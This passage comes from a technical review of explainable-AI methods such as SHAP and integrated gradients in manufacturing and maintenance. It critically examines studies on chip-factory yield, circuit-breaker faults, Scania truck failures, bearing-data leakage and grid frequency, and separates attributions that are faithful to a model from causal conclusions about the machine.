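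- The user decides from the attribution alone and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

Under these premises, no rule can guarantee better results than random guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Two models can have the same attribution under completeness but respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature. Suppose a model's only feature is a pump's temperature, and it predicts a risk of 10% at the baseline of 60 °C and 30% at the present temperature of 90 °C. Completeness attributes 20 percentage points to temperature, whatever the model predicts in between. Cooling the pump by five degrees lowers the predicted risk in a model where risk rises steadily with temperature, but raises it in one where risk climbs to 35% at 85 °C and then falls. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Someone can use the same construction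 to build a model whose explanations hide a feature it uses.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

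This result no longer applies if the engineer drops the last premise and runs the model again. Checking whether cooling by five degrees lowers the predicted risk takes one extra evaluation. Checking whether the output changes anywhere in a range takes more, but still only a few for a single feature. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the engineer wants to detect a change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Five random evaluations will find it at least 92% of the time, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. For ten features at once, they estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations are needed.

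The engineer can also reject the premise about model classes. In a linear model, SHAP values show the direction of each effect, and a model constrained so that risk never falls as temperature rises cannot behave like the second model above. The engineer can also choose a baseline within a few degrees of the present temperature. The attribution then describes local behaviour, but it no longer compares the pump with a healthy one.

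### Faithful, stable and without ties

A preprint from May 2026 turns the gauge example into a general claim. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. The three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and no peer-reviewed version is known. Their premises are:

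- Faithful: whenever a model gives one feature a larger overall importance than another, the ranking does too.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.
- For any two features in a correlated group, some training runs produce a model that ranks the first higher, and others produce a model that ranks the second higher.

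The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one gauge first, say gauge 1, and a stable ranking keeps it first for every model. But gauge 2 is more important in the model *x*₂, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues also had a computer check this proof and many related results. Such a check can find errors in the deductions but can't show whether the premises are suitable.

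Correlation alone does not guarantee the last premise, so the result is narrower than the title suggests. If vibration and temperature are correlated but every retrained model ranks vibration higher, one ranking can have all three properties. Caraker and colleagues derive the premise for features that are interchangeable in the data, which fits duplicate gauges better than it fits most pairs of sensors.

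To find out how often rankings change in practice, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

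The preprint's introduction wrongly describes this figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. A single unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if both features are unimportant, and a table with 100 features contains 4,950 pairs. The survey shows that small changes in order are common, but not how often the main conclusion of a report would change.

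As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues train about 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. They call this DASH. Gauge 1 and gauge 2 then come out about equal, and the engineer reports a tie. The number of models needed depends on how clearly two features differ. For an error rate of 5%, it is about

*M* = 2.71 × (*σ*/Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If Δ is a third of *σ*, 25 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of *σ*, the formula gives 120.

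In the preprint's experiments on artificial data, averaging reduced the rate of reversed orderings from 16–19% to 3–4%. For one pair of features in a cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. These rates are higher than the one claimed in the preprint's summary, which is below 1% with 25 models.

Engineers can reject any of the premises, though each choice has different drawbacks. They can give up completeness and accept ties, as DASH does, or merge the two gauges into one feature before training. They can also choose a training method that treats duplicates alike. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, always gives two identical gauges equal weight, so retraining doesn't reverse their order. Random forests also tend to even out the importance of correlated features, because each tree is trained separately. Boosted trees are more likely to give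 extra importance to whichever feature they happen to use first.

Stability across retrained models may also be unnecessary. A plant that has frozen and archived one model needs an explanation of that model, and an average over 25 others could be misleading. If the installed model uses only gauge 1, an average that ranks gauge 1 equal to another gauge would wrongly suggest that the prediction is partly protected against a failure of gauge 1. For debugging a model in service, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about which orderings are unstable.

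## Whether an explanation describes the machine: causes and correlations

A model that predicts failures can use any reading that helps separate faulty machines from sound ones, and many such readings are not causes. Engineers often conclude that a feature causes failures because the model predicts them well and a faithful explanation ranks that feature first. This conclusion about the machine does not follow, because accuracy and faithfulness concern only the model and its records.

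### A useful gauge with no information about the fault

Suppose a faulty bearing produces heat. Gauge 1, on the bearing's housing, reads the heat from the fault plus the ambient temperature. Gauge 2, on the wall, reads only the ambient temperature. With everything measured from its average,

*x*₁ = fault + ambient, *x*₂ = ambient

The best model is *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers the fault exactly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction.

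If the fault adds 1 degree and the room is 2 degrees warmer than average, the gauges read 3 and 2. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the interventional SHAP values are +3 and −2. They add up to the output of 1 and are faithful to the model. But gauge 2 alone carries no information about the fault, because the room's temperature does not depend on whether the bearing is damaged. An operator would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that warm rooms protect bearings.

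The ranking can mislead even more on a cold day. If the room is 2 degrees colder than average, the same fault gives readings of −1 and −2. The attributions are then −1 and +2, so the wall gauge ranks as the top reason for the alarm.

Gauge 2 is a suppressor variable, which helps the model only by cancelling noise in gauge 1. If two bearings have the same reading on gauge 1, the one in the colder room must be getting more heat from a fault.

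### Which methods give credit to a suppressor

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that most uses of attributions assume, without saying so, that the method has what they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when that feature, taken alone, is statistically related to the target. They list the methods known to lack it, including SHAP in both its interventional and conditional forms, LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactuals.

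The next table shows several methods applied to the warm-room example, assuming that the fault's heat and the ambient temperature are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

| Method | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP; integrated gradients from the average | +3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 4 | 2 |
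| Smallest change that brings the output to zero | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP gives gauge 2 no credit when gauge 2 is added first, but some when it is added after gauge 1. The counterfactual in the fifth row lowers gauge 1 and raises gauge 2. Heating the room could not produce this change, since both gauges would rise and the output would stay at 1.

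Only the last method, Pattern, gives gauge 2 a zero. It measures how each feature varies together with the model's output over the whole dataset. In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, a few other methods also give the suppressor zero, such as FIRM, which measures how much the average output changes with one feature. All of these methods use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

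*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from an earlier benchmark. The test data were 100 artificial datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images in two classes. The right half of each image held only noise, some of which it shared with the informative upper left corner. The researchers trained linear classifiers and scored how well each method separated informative pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6 however clear the signal was, while Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. These high scores are unsurprising, because the benchmark defines importance as a statistical link to the class, which is almost exactly what Pattern measures. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the test to non-linear problems, with sixteen methods and three types of network.

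Choosing a simpler model does not help, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is about as readable as a model can be. Faithfulness tests don't reveal the problem either. Setting gauge 2 to its average raises the output from 1 to 3, so a deletion test would confirm that gauge 2 matters.

### Is gauge 2 important?

However, the model does use gauge 2. Chen and colleagues, who compared interventional and conditional values on loan and gene data, argued in 2020 that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself, and that attributions should then credit the features it uses. That information is valuable here because if the wall gauge breaks and always shows the average, the model's fault estimate will be three times too large on a warm day, and someone responsible for the sensors needs to know this. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on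 the output may be useful for debugging, but they consider analysing a model without its training data insufficient.

The two sides are answering different questions, which supports the main demand of Haufe and colleagues. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. For the bearing, no single list of scores can show which gauges must work (both), which gauge alone tells us something about the fault (gauge 1), and which reading we should change to prevent the fault (neither).

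Their association property is harder to defend as a general requirement. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is independently open half the time. Neither valve alone is then associated with failure, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero, although closing the open valve would prevent the failure. Wilming and colleagues mention such cancellations and consider them rather irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation is unlikely, since if one valve were open 40% of the time, some association with failure would remain. But that association may be too weak to detect in a limited set of records.

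### Common causes and symptoms

A feature can be strongly correlated with a fault without causing it. Suppose half of a plant's pumps run at high load, which heats the oil and wears out the pumps. Of these pumps, 90% have hot oil and 40% fail. Of the other pumps, at low load, 10% have hot oil and 10% fail. At either load, the oil's temperature makes no difference to the risk of failure.

The records will show failures in 37% of pumps with hot oil and 13% of those with cool oil. A model that receives only the oil temperature will predict these rates correctly. The average risk is 25%, so hot oil gets an attribution of +12 percentage points, but installing an oil cooler would not prevent any failures. Load is a confounder, which means that it causes both the feature (hot oil) and the fault. If the plant has recorded the load, an engineer can compare pumps at the same load and average the results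 over both loads, which gives a risk of 25% whether the oil is hot or cool.

Treating a symptom as a cause is a similar error. A worn gear gets louder, so a microphone may predict gear failures better than any other sensor. Soundproofing would lower the predicted risk but leave the gear just as worn. A symptom can still help an engineer find the damage.

| Feature | Related to the fault on its own? | Would changing it prevent the fault? |
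|---|---|---|
| cause, such as load | usually | yes |
| reading with a common cause, such as oil temperature | yes | no |
| symptom, such as noise | yes | no |
| suppressor, such as the wall gauge | no | no |

All four can have large attributions. A method with the association property would exclude only the suppressor, so it could still rank the oil temperature or the noise first.

### What a causal diagram adds

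To tell a cause from a symptom or a confounded reading, an engineer needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph must include unmeasured common causes, and its arrows must point the right way, but records alone often can't establish either. If vibration and heat always occur together, the data fit equally well whether vibration causes heat, heat causes vibration or a worn bearing causes both. Haufe and colleagues cite a result that reliable advice on which inputs to change requires, in general, perfect knowledge of the causal equations, and that observational data can't provide this knowledge. Engineers have an advantage over, say, economists, because they know how the machine is built and in what order its process steps run.

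*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) suggests using causality instead of interventional or conditional values when features are correlated. Causal Shapley values, which let a change in one feature affect those downstream of it, depend on the choice of causal graph. If *x*₂ is the wall thermometer's reading, changing it does not affect gauge 1, and the attributions in the warm-room example are again +3 and −2. If *x*₂ is the room's temperature, which affects gauge 1, they become +2 and −1. Some variants count only the orders that add causes before their effects, and these give +1 and 0.

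Even with the right graph, causal Shapley values describe the model's output, not the fault. For the model that receives only the oil temperature, the causal Shapley value of hot oil is still +12 points, because heating the oil does change the prediction. The graph of the features can't correct this because the load is not a feature.

### An experiment in a chip factory

Changing the machine is a more direct way to find out. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, did this at a factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where Hitachi ABB Power Grids makes transistor chips. They had records of 1,197 batches (about 1.8 million chips), with 3,614 parameters from 200 processes. They also had each batch's yield, the share of chips that passed the final electrical tests. To keep the real figures secret, the company rescaled the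 yield so that the worst batch had 0 and the best had 100. On this scale, the average was 82.1.

They trained boosted trees to predict the yield. On 240 held-out batches, the predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. They then calculated each process's importance by adding up the mean absolute SHAP values of its parameters. Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, came first with 4.18, and process 166, an etching step, was second with 2.30. For 159 of the 200 processes, the importance was below 0.1.

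The parameters of these two processes were measurements that nobody could set directly. The plant's engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so Senoner and colleagues added up the SHAP values for each process and averaged them by machine. In both processes, one machine did best and at least two did much worse. Held-back batches that had passed through both of the best machines had a yield 22.7 points higher than the other held-back batches, but they could have differed in many other ways.

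For the experiment, the company divided a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips, into four groups of six. Each group went through either the worst or the best machine in each of the two processes, and through identical machines everywhere else. The yields, on the same scale, were as follows.

| | Process 166: worst machine | Process 166: best machine |
|---|---|---|
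| **Process 25: worst machine** | 38.2 (control) | 85.7 |
| **Process 25: best machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The choice of machine clearly affected the yield, and no analysis of the old records could have established this. The company's experts later suggested physical causes. Two of the implantation machines tend to contaminate the wafers with particles, and one type of etching machine has a loading mechanism that scratches them. The SHAP values had identified the right processes but gave no information about particles or scratches.

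### Why the ranking reversed

SHAP ranked process 25 first, but changing it alone raised the yield by only 12.4 points, while changing process 166 alone raised it by 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that importance is an average over all batches, so it depends on how often a bad machine was used as well as how much harm it did. The plant had used the bad machines in process 25 more often. Suppose two bad machines each lower the yield by 15 points, and one handles 16% of batches while the other handles 10%. The average absolute attribution is 2 × share × (1 − share) × 15, which is 4.0 for the first machine and 2.7 for the second.

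This explains why a process can rank first without offering the largest gain for a single batch. It does not fully explain the experiment, because the SHAP values for individual machines also failed to predict the outcome.

| Gain from replacing the worst machine with the best | Process 25 | Process 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the machines' average SHAP values | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Measured, with the worst machine in the other process | 12.4 | 47.5 |
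| Measured, with the best machine in the other process | 0.3 | 35.4 |

By the SHAP values, the two changes should have helped about equally. The measured gains from the separate changes also don't sum to the gain from making both. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to damaged chips being impossible to restore, but that would produce the opposite pattern. If each bad machine ruined some of the chips, the two together could lower the yield by at most 0.3 + 35.4 = 35.7 points, and the control group lost 47.8. Either the bad machines do extra harm in combination, or the groups of six wafers differed by chance. It is hard to tell which, because the study gives no margins of error for the four yields. The large effect of process 166 appears in both comparisons, but the benefit of changing process 25 is much less certain.

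### What the reductions of 21.7% and 51.3% compare

The gain of 47.8 points is the difference between the best and worst choices of machines, and few ordinary batches would have gone through both of the worst machines. The study's headline result is therefore a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, which compares the group with both improvements to the average of the historical batches. With the rescaled yields, the shortfall from 100 drops from 17.9 to 14.0, a nearly identical reduction of 21.8%.

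That comparison is weaker than the one between the four groups, because the six wafers came from one batch and the historical batches were made at other times. About half of the historical batches had a yield above 85.5, so 86.0 was roughly typical. The new routing helps by avoiding the bad batches that pull down the average.

Hitachi ABB then used the method on another transistor chip, which had an unexplained low yield. The analysis pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers made one change in each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* credits a reduction of over 50% to "one experiment", but the engineers only compared yield before and after the changes, without a group of wafers made the old way at the same time. Anything else that changed that summer could have contributed.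 The company also picked this chip because its yield was low, and an unusually poor result often improves somewhat by itself. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), so chance variation between individual chips is an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that the two changes caused the improvement.

### What simpler methods missed

Senoner and colleagues also tried the lasso, a sparse linear method. For the first chip, it kept only one parameter, from process 25, and missed process 166, which had the larger effect in the experiment. Adding squares and products of parameters did not help. For the second chip, the extended lasso set all coefficients to zero. A single decision tree did not show that the worst etching machine did any harm.

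These failures are good evidence that a linear analysis can miss a real cause, but they don't show that SHAP was necessary. Since the remedy was to choose a machine, a table of the average yield for each machine in each process would be a stronger baseline than the lasso. A random forest, analysed in the same way, led to the same two processes and the same machines. The result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one algorithm, but both models learned from the same records and would share any confounding in them.

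Senoner and colleagues state that their method relies on correlations and that only an experiment can confirm an improvement. They add that it can't find a cause that never varies. If an oven always runs at the same wrong temperature, the records contain no batches made at a better one, so a model can't learn that the temperature is wrong.

### Later studies in factories

Later work often stops before the experiment. In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied the moulding of plastic trim for car windscreens. They used SHAP to pick the most important of 16 controllable settings, then varied each setting in the model to find the range with the fewest predicted defects. They report that the defect rate fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with one type of boosted trees and 0.13% with another. However, their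 evidence is 7,990 production records from 2020, not a new production run. Both models also missed 25 of the 40 defective parts in the test data, so a range that the model predicts to be safe may not be.

*Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) addresses the causal question of which lots of LEDs a factory should rework. It estimates from production data that a better policy for choosing these lots would significantly increase the value of the rework step, and it recommends adopting that policy. It also notes that such data can hardly show how changes to the product recipe affect yield. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in a Siemens factory, but the experiment tested whether heatmaps help workers spot defects, not whether explanations identify causes.

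To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 1.00% to 0.21%, a trial of the moulding settings would need about 1,500 parts made with the old settings and 1,500 with the new ones. At the production rate in the 2020 records, the plant would make that many in only about two weeks.

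## Fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when its data suggest a failure is near, rather than after it fails or on a fixed schedule. Several people usually deal with an alarm before anyone repairs the machine, and each needs something different from an explanation.

### From alarm to work order

Suppose a pump's alarm sounds with vibration and temperature readings both high. A technician first has to rule out a false reading. An attribution suggests which sensor to check first, and if the vibration sensor turns out to be loose, the search may end there. For this purpose, the explanation has to be faithful to the model, but it doesn't have to contain any information about the pump.

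The next task is to find the damaged part. An explanation can narrow the search only if the model's features correspond to parts. For example, a peak at a bearing's defect frequency corresponds to that bearing.

Someone then has to decide what to repair and when, based on what the inspection finds, how long the part is likely to last and what a shutdown costs, none of which attributions include.

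After the repair, the crew knows whether the part was damaged, and the model's developer can use their findings to check the model, but only if the plant records them. If the model raised alarms for thirty pumps with undamaged bearings and the explanations ranked temperature first every time, the developer has good reason to examine how the model uses temperature.

### A weak spring in a circuit breaker

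High-voltage circuit breakers cut off the current when something goes wrong on the grid. Operators often replace them after a few decades, although many still work. In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) tried to find worn parts from the vibration and sound of a breaker as it opens, without training a model on examples of faults.

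They recorded 340 openings of one breaker in a laboratory, using three vibration sensors and a microphone. For 60 openings the breaker was in normal condition. For the rest, they set the spring tension to 110% or 90% of normal, thinned the oil in the damper, or combined a weak spring with thin oil. The analysis had five steps:

1. Turn the first half-second of each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
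2. Train an autoencoder on healthy openings only. This is a network that compresses its input, here to 80 numbers, and then reconstructs it. An opening counts as faulty if the reconstruction error is at least three standard deviations above the healthy average.
3. Sort the compressed openings into five clusters by similarity.
4. Train a small classifier to reproduce the clusters, and explain its output with integrated gradients, using the average healthy spectrogram as the baseline.
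5. Condense each heatmap into a grid of four frequency bands and five intervals of 100 milliseconds.

The autoencoder detected 275 of the 280 faulty openings. The clusters matched the true condition for 326 of the 340 openings, and 13 of the 14 errors confused a weak spring alone with a weak spring and thin oil. However, the study seems to have used the same 60 healthy openings for both training and testing, so it gives little indication of how often a new healthy opening would trigger an alarm.

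The healthy openings also formed two visible subgroups, one for each day of recording. Hsu and colleagues suggest that room temperature or gas pressure may have caused this split, and note that the faults made a much larger difference. But if they recorded each fault on a different day, the day could account for part of the separation between clusters. Restoring the breaker to normal after each fault and recording it again would show how much.

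To test the heatmaps, they zeroed up to 30% of the points in each spectrogram. The classifier's confidence changed much more when they zeroed the points with the highest attributions than when they zeroed random points, which is good evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to the classifier. The tests on simulated jet engines lacked this comparison with random points.

But the classifier only reproduces the clusters, so the test doesn't show that an engineer could identify a weak spring from a grid. High frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds stand out for both the weak spring and the thin oil. Hsu and colleagues knew the fault behind every recording and could have asked breaker engineers to name it from the grid, but they report no such trial. They also report no comparison with subtracting a healthy spectrogram from a faulty one, which requires no explanation method. Their conclusion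 that the explanations achieve "fault diagnostics" for previously unseen faults is therefore untested.

### How long a bearing will last

*CARLE* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) addresses the timing of repairs by predicting the remaining useful life of bearings from two laboratory datasets, XJTU-SY and PRONOSTIA. In XJTU-SY, 15 bearings ran to failure under three combinations of speed and load, with 1.28 seconds of vibration recorded every minute in two directions. Seven features summarize the signal in each direction: energy, dominant frequency, entropy (randomness), kurtosis (how extreme the peaks are), skewness, mean and standard deviation. A neural network processes these features, and a random forest makes the final prediction.

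For XJTU-SY, the training data came from one combination of speed and load. The absolute error, averaged over five bearings, was 0.06 for that combination and 0.11 and 0.19 for the other two. The size of the errors suggests that the true values fall evenly from 1 for a new bearing to 0 at failure. If so, always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25, which is only modestly worse than the model's highest error of 0.19.

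Razzaq and Zhao used LIME to explain one early and one late point of wear in each dataset, and SHAP to explain the model as a whole. Standard deviation ranked first overall, followed by dominant frequency, and entropy ranked last. They interpret a high standard deviation as a sign of looseness or contamination, and shifts in the dominant frequency as signs of cracks in the bearing's rings. They therefore conclude that the predictions reflect "the underlying physical processes of bearing degradation".

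The paper checks its feature ranking only by comparing it with what the features are supposed to mean. Almost any ranking would have passed, because the paper links each feature to several kinds of damage. Lubrication failure and contamination each appear under four of the seven features. The paper also attributes entropy's low rank to the short time windows.

The interpretation of the dominant frequency is also doubtful because, as in their LRP study, the software searches only up to three times the shaft speed. This range excludes the basic frequency of a typical outer-ring or inner-ring fault.

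Razzaq and Zhao had information on how the bearings failed, so they could have run a more informative test by checking whether attributions differed between bearings with outer-ring damage and bearings with other faults.

### Scania trucks and 2,928 false alarms

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, June 2026) used records from working trucks to predict failures of an engine part that Scania does not identify. SurvCF(t) used the same records in its search for longer predicted lives.

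*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scania prepared the data. A part counts as failed if a workshop replaced or repaired it. The sensor data include eight coded counters and six histograms. A histogram might show, for example, how far a truck has driven in each range of outside temperature. The *time_step* column records how long the part has been in use on the truck.

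Dimidov and colleagues kept only the last readout from each truck, added its specifications and trained boosted trees to sort the trucks into five classes. Class 0 means no failure is near, classes 1 to 3 mean one is approaching, and class 4 means the part is about to fail. The results for the 5,045 test trucks were as follows.

| True class | Trucks | Predicted class 0 | Predicted classes 1–3 | Predicted class 4 |
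|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,903 | 1,756 | 219 | 2,928 |
| 1–3 | 82 | 6 | 3 | 73 |
| 4 | 60 | 8 | 1 | 51 |

The model caught 51 of the 60 trucks in class 4, but it also put 60% of the healthy trucks there. The scoring rule encourages this. A warning that is too early or unnecessary costs 7 to 10 points, and one that is too late or missing costs 200 to 500. In particular, putting a healthy truck in class 4 costs 10 points, and putting a class-4 truck in class 0 costs 500. If a truck must belong to one of these two classes and has a probability *p* of being in class 4, flagging it is cheaper when

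10 × (1 − *p*) < 500 × *p*

which is true for any *p* above about 2%.

The model by Dimidov and colleagues had a total cost of 37,733 points, of which 29,280 came from 2,928 false alarms. Putting every truck in class 4 without any model would score 49,671, the same as the earlier XGBoost model they list. Their own model's total is about a quarter lower. They acknowledge that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance, in which workshops inspect most trucks anyway.

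Suppose one of the 2,928 trucks arrives at a workshop with a SHAP plot of its prediction. The plot might show that a short service time and a high value of counter 666_0 raised the score for class 4. This could help the mechanic catch an error in the data. Kharazian and colleagues warn that counters can restart from zero after a software update to a truck's control unit, so the mechanic could check the service history for one.

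The plot explains why the score is high, but true and false alarms both have high scores, so the plot can't show that the alarm is false. The test results are more useful for judging that. Of the 3,052 trucks the model put in class 4, only 51 (about one in 60) belonged there, and another 73 belonged in classes 1 to 3.

The plot also does not identify the damage. Scania's engineers can presumably look up what counter 666_0 measures, but a total of some kind of use does not show which seal or spring has worn out. "False" here means only that no repair was recorded soon afterwards, so the part may have been worn but not replaced.

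### A clue in the service time

The SHAP plots are more useful to the developer. In the summary over all classes, *time_step* has the largest effect. Low and medium values push the prediction towards class 4, while high values push it towards class 0. One would expect the opposite, since a part that has run longer has had more time to wear.

The way the records end could explain this. In the training data, a failed part's record stops at the repair, while a healthy part's record continues to the end of the study, so failed parts probably tend to have shorter records. The validation and test records stop at a randomly chosen readout, to imitate a prediction in the middle of a truck's life. Many healthy trucks therefore have short records too, and a model that associates short records with failure will flag them.

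The error rates fit this explanation. The model put 14% of the healthy training trucks in class 4, but 60% of the healthy test trucks. Overfitting probably contributed to the increase, since the model correctly classified all 262 training trucks in classes 1 to 3 but only one of the 82 test trucks in those classes. Dimidov and colleagues do not discuss the possible shortcut. They could test for it by cutting the training records at random readouts too, retraining the model and counting the false alarms again.

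### When a model recognises the bearing

Explanations are less likely to expose a shortcut that resembles a real fault. Much research on bearings uses the Case Western Reserve recordings, which supplied the 107.3 Hz example in the section on heatmaps. The university made pits of several sizes in a set of bearings and recorded each bearing at four motor loads. If researchers train a network on some loads and test it on others, the same bearings appear in both the training and test data, so the network can score well by recognising individual bearings instead of faults.

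Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 studies on this dataset had a design open to such errors. They also examined 18 papers from 2025 on this and other bearing datasets. Eight split the data at random, nine by operating condition, and one did not specify its method. All but one reported results above 97%.

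In earlier experiments that excluded the test bearings from training, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between about 40% and 60%. Training on fewer bearings could have caused some of that drop, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. In an artificial example, they gave each recording three features that indicated a fault and 48 that each identified one bearing. The fault features alone allow at most 90.3% accuracy. Logistic regression exceeded this limit when the test recordings came from the training bearings, but not when they came from new ones.

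A better train-test split can't fully prevent leakage in the Case Western Reserve data. All the healthy recordings come from a single pair of bearings, so any division of them causes leakage, as *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out. Vieira and colleagues leave these recordings out and instead take healthy signals from the undamaged end of the motor in the fault experiments. They use the bearing at one end for training and the bearing at the other end for testing.

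Researchers demonstrated this leakage by splitting the data differently, without explaining any model. In the artificial example, the coefficients of the logistic regression would reveal it immediately, because 48 columns each stand for one bearing. A network that receives a raw waveform has no such columns. The peculiarities of a bearing and its mounting may appear at the same high frequencies as damage, so a heatmap could look convincing whether the network detects the damage or recognizes the bearing. An explanation reveals a shortcut most clearly when the model relies on something the fault would not affect, such as the noise below 50 Hz in the recordings of spoken digits.

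### Features that look sensible

Of the three main studies above, only the one on circuit breakers tested its explanations, and it tested them against the model. None compared explanations with known faults, asked engineers to judge them or followed up a repair. Three studies are not a representative sample, but *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a similar gap in explainable AI research in general. The figure in its title covers tests with people in all fields, so it doesn't show how many maintenance studies use known faults or repair outcomes. The paper adds that consulting one or two experts while building a model does not replace a test, because experts can be far too confident that they understand explanation methods they helped to design.

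Studies often note that the top features make sense instead of testing the explanation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning*, which uses 10,000 artificial records of a milling machine. Processing temperature has the largest SHAP values, and they write that this "aligns with engineering intuition". The model's inputs also include the label "heat dissipation fault", which records one of the failures the model is supposed to predict and so gives the model part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues treat the label's strong effect as confirmation that heat management matters.

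The study's figures suggest a more basic problem, because they don't fit a label that is 0 for "no failure" and 1 for "failure". The best model has a mean squared error of 0.896 and accounts for 77.4% of the variance, so the quantity it predicts must have a variance of about 0.896/0.226 = 4.0. A 0/1 label can't have a variance above 0.25. The decision tree's largest error is 4.0, but a tree trained on zeros and ones can't be wrong by more than 1.

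The model was probably predicting air temperature. The study reports a correlation of 0.88 between air temperature and processing temperature, and the square of 0.88 is 0.774, which matches the share of variance that the best model accounts for. If this is right, processing temperature ranked first because it follows air temperature, and the SHAP plot, although it looked sensible, has nothing to do with failures.

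A sensible feature ranking is weak evidence that the model and the explanation are right, because it is nearly as likely when either is wrong. Engineers choose features that they expect to matter, so the top-ranked one will usually have a plausible connection to some fault. Zhao and colleagues used records generated by known rules, so they could have run a stricter test by comparing the SHAP values with those rules.

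Tests on real machines can be inexpensive. In the circuit-breaker study, engineers could have looked at 20 grids without knowing the conditions and chosen one of the four faults for each. Guessing would give about five correct answers, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of 12 or more. In a plant, someone could write down the part the explanation points to before the mechanic opens the machine, then record which part was damaged. The plant should compare the hit rate with the rate it would get by always naming the part most often damaged.

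## Power grids, structures, fluid flow and control

A sensible-looking feature ranking is weak evidence, because almost every sensor on a machine has some connection with some fault. Physics can provide a stricter test where it predicts the size of an effect or the result of a change, as it does for power grids, concrete beams and fluid flow. Controllers and production plans pose a further difficulty, because each decision affects the next.

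### Why the grid frequency jumps on the hour

The alternating current in continental Europe has nearly the same frequency everywhere, about 50 Hz. The frequency rises when power stations supply more than consumers use and falls when they supply less. Until control systems react, it changes at roughly the rate

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*E*)

where *f*₀ is 50 Hz, Δ*P* is the surplus of power and *E* is the energy of the spinning generators. Wind and solar plants usually add little to *E*, so the same surplus moves the frequency faster in a grid that relies on them.

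In *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021), Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut trained boosted trees to predict how far and how fast the frequency moves in each hour, and explained the trees with SHAP values. Rapid changes in generation, especially from hydropower, were important to the model's predictions. They linked longer-lasting imbalances to forecasting errors and to the slow rise and fall of solar power.

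Electricity trading could explain the rapid changes in frequency. Suppose demand rises steadily by 4 GW per hour. If power stations sell their output in hourly blocks, each holds its output constant for an hour, and total output then jumps by 4 GW. Supply is 2 GW too low just before the jump and 2 GW too high just after it, so the frequency rises sharply. With quarter-hourly blocks, each jump is 1 GW and the imbalance never exceeds 0.5 GW.

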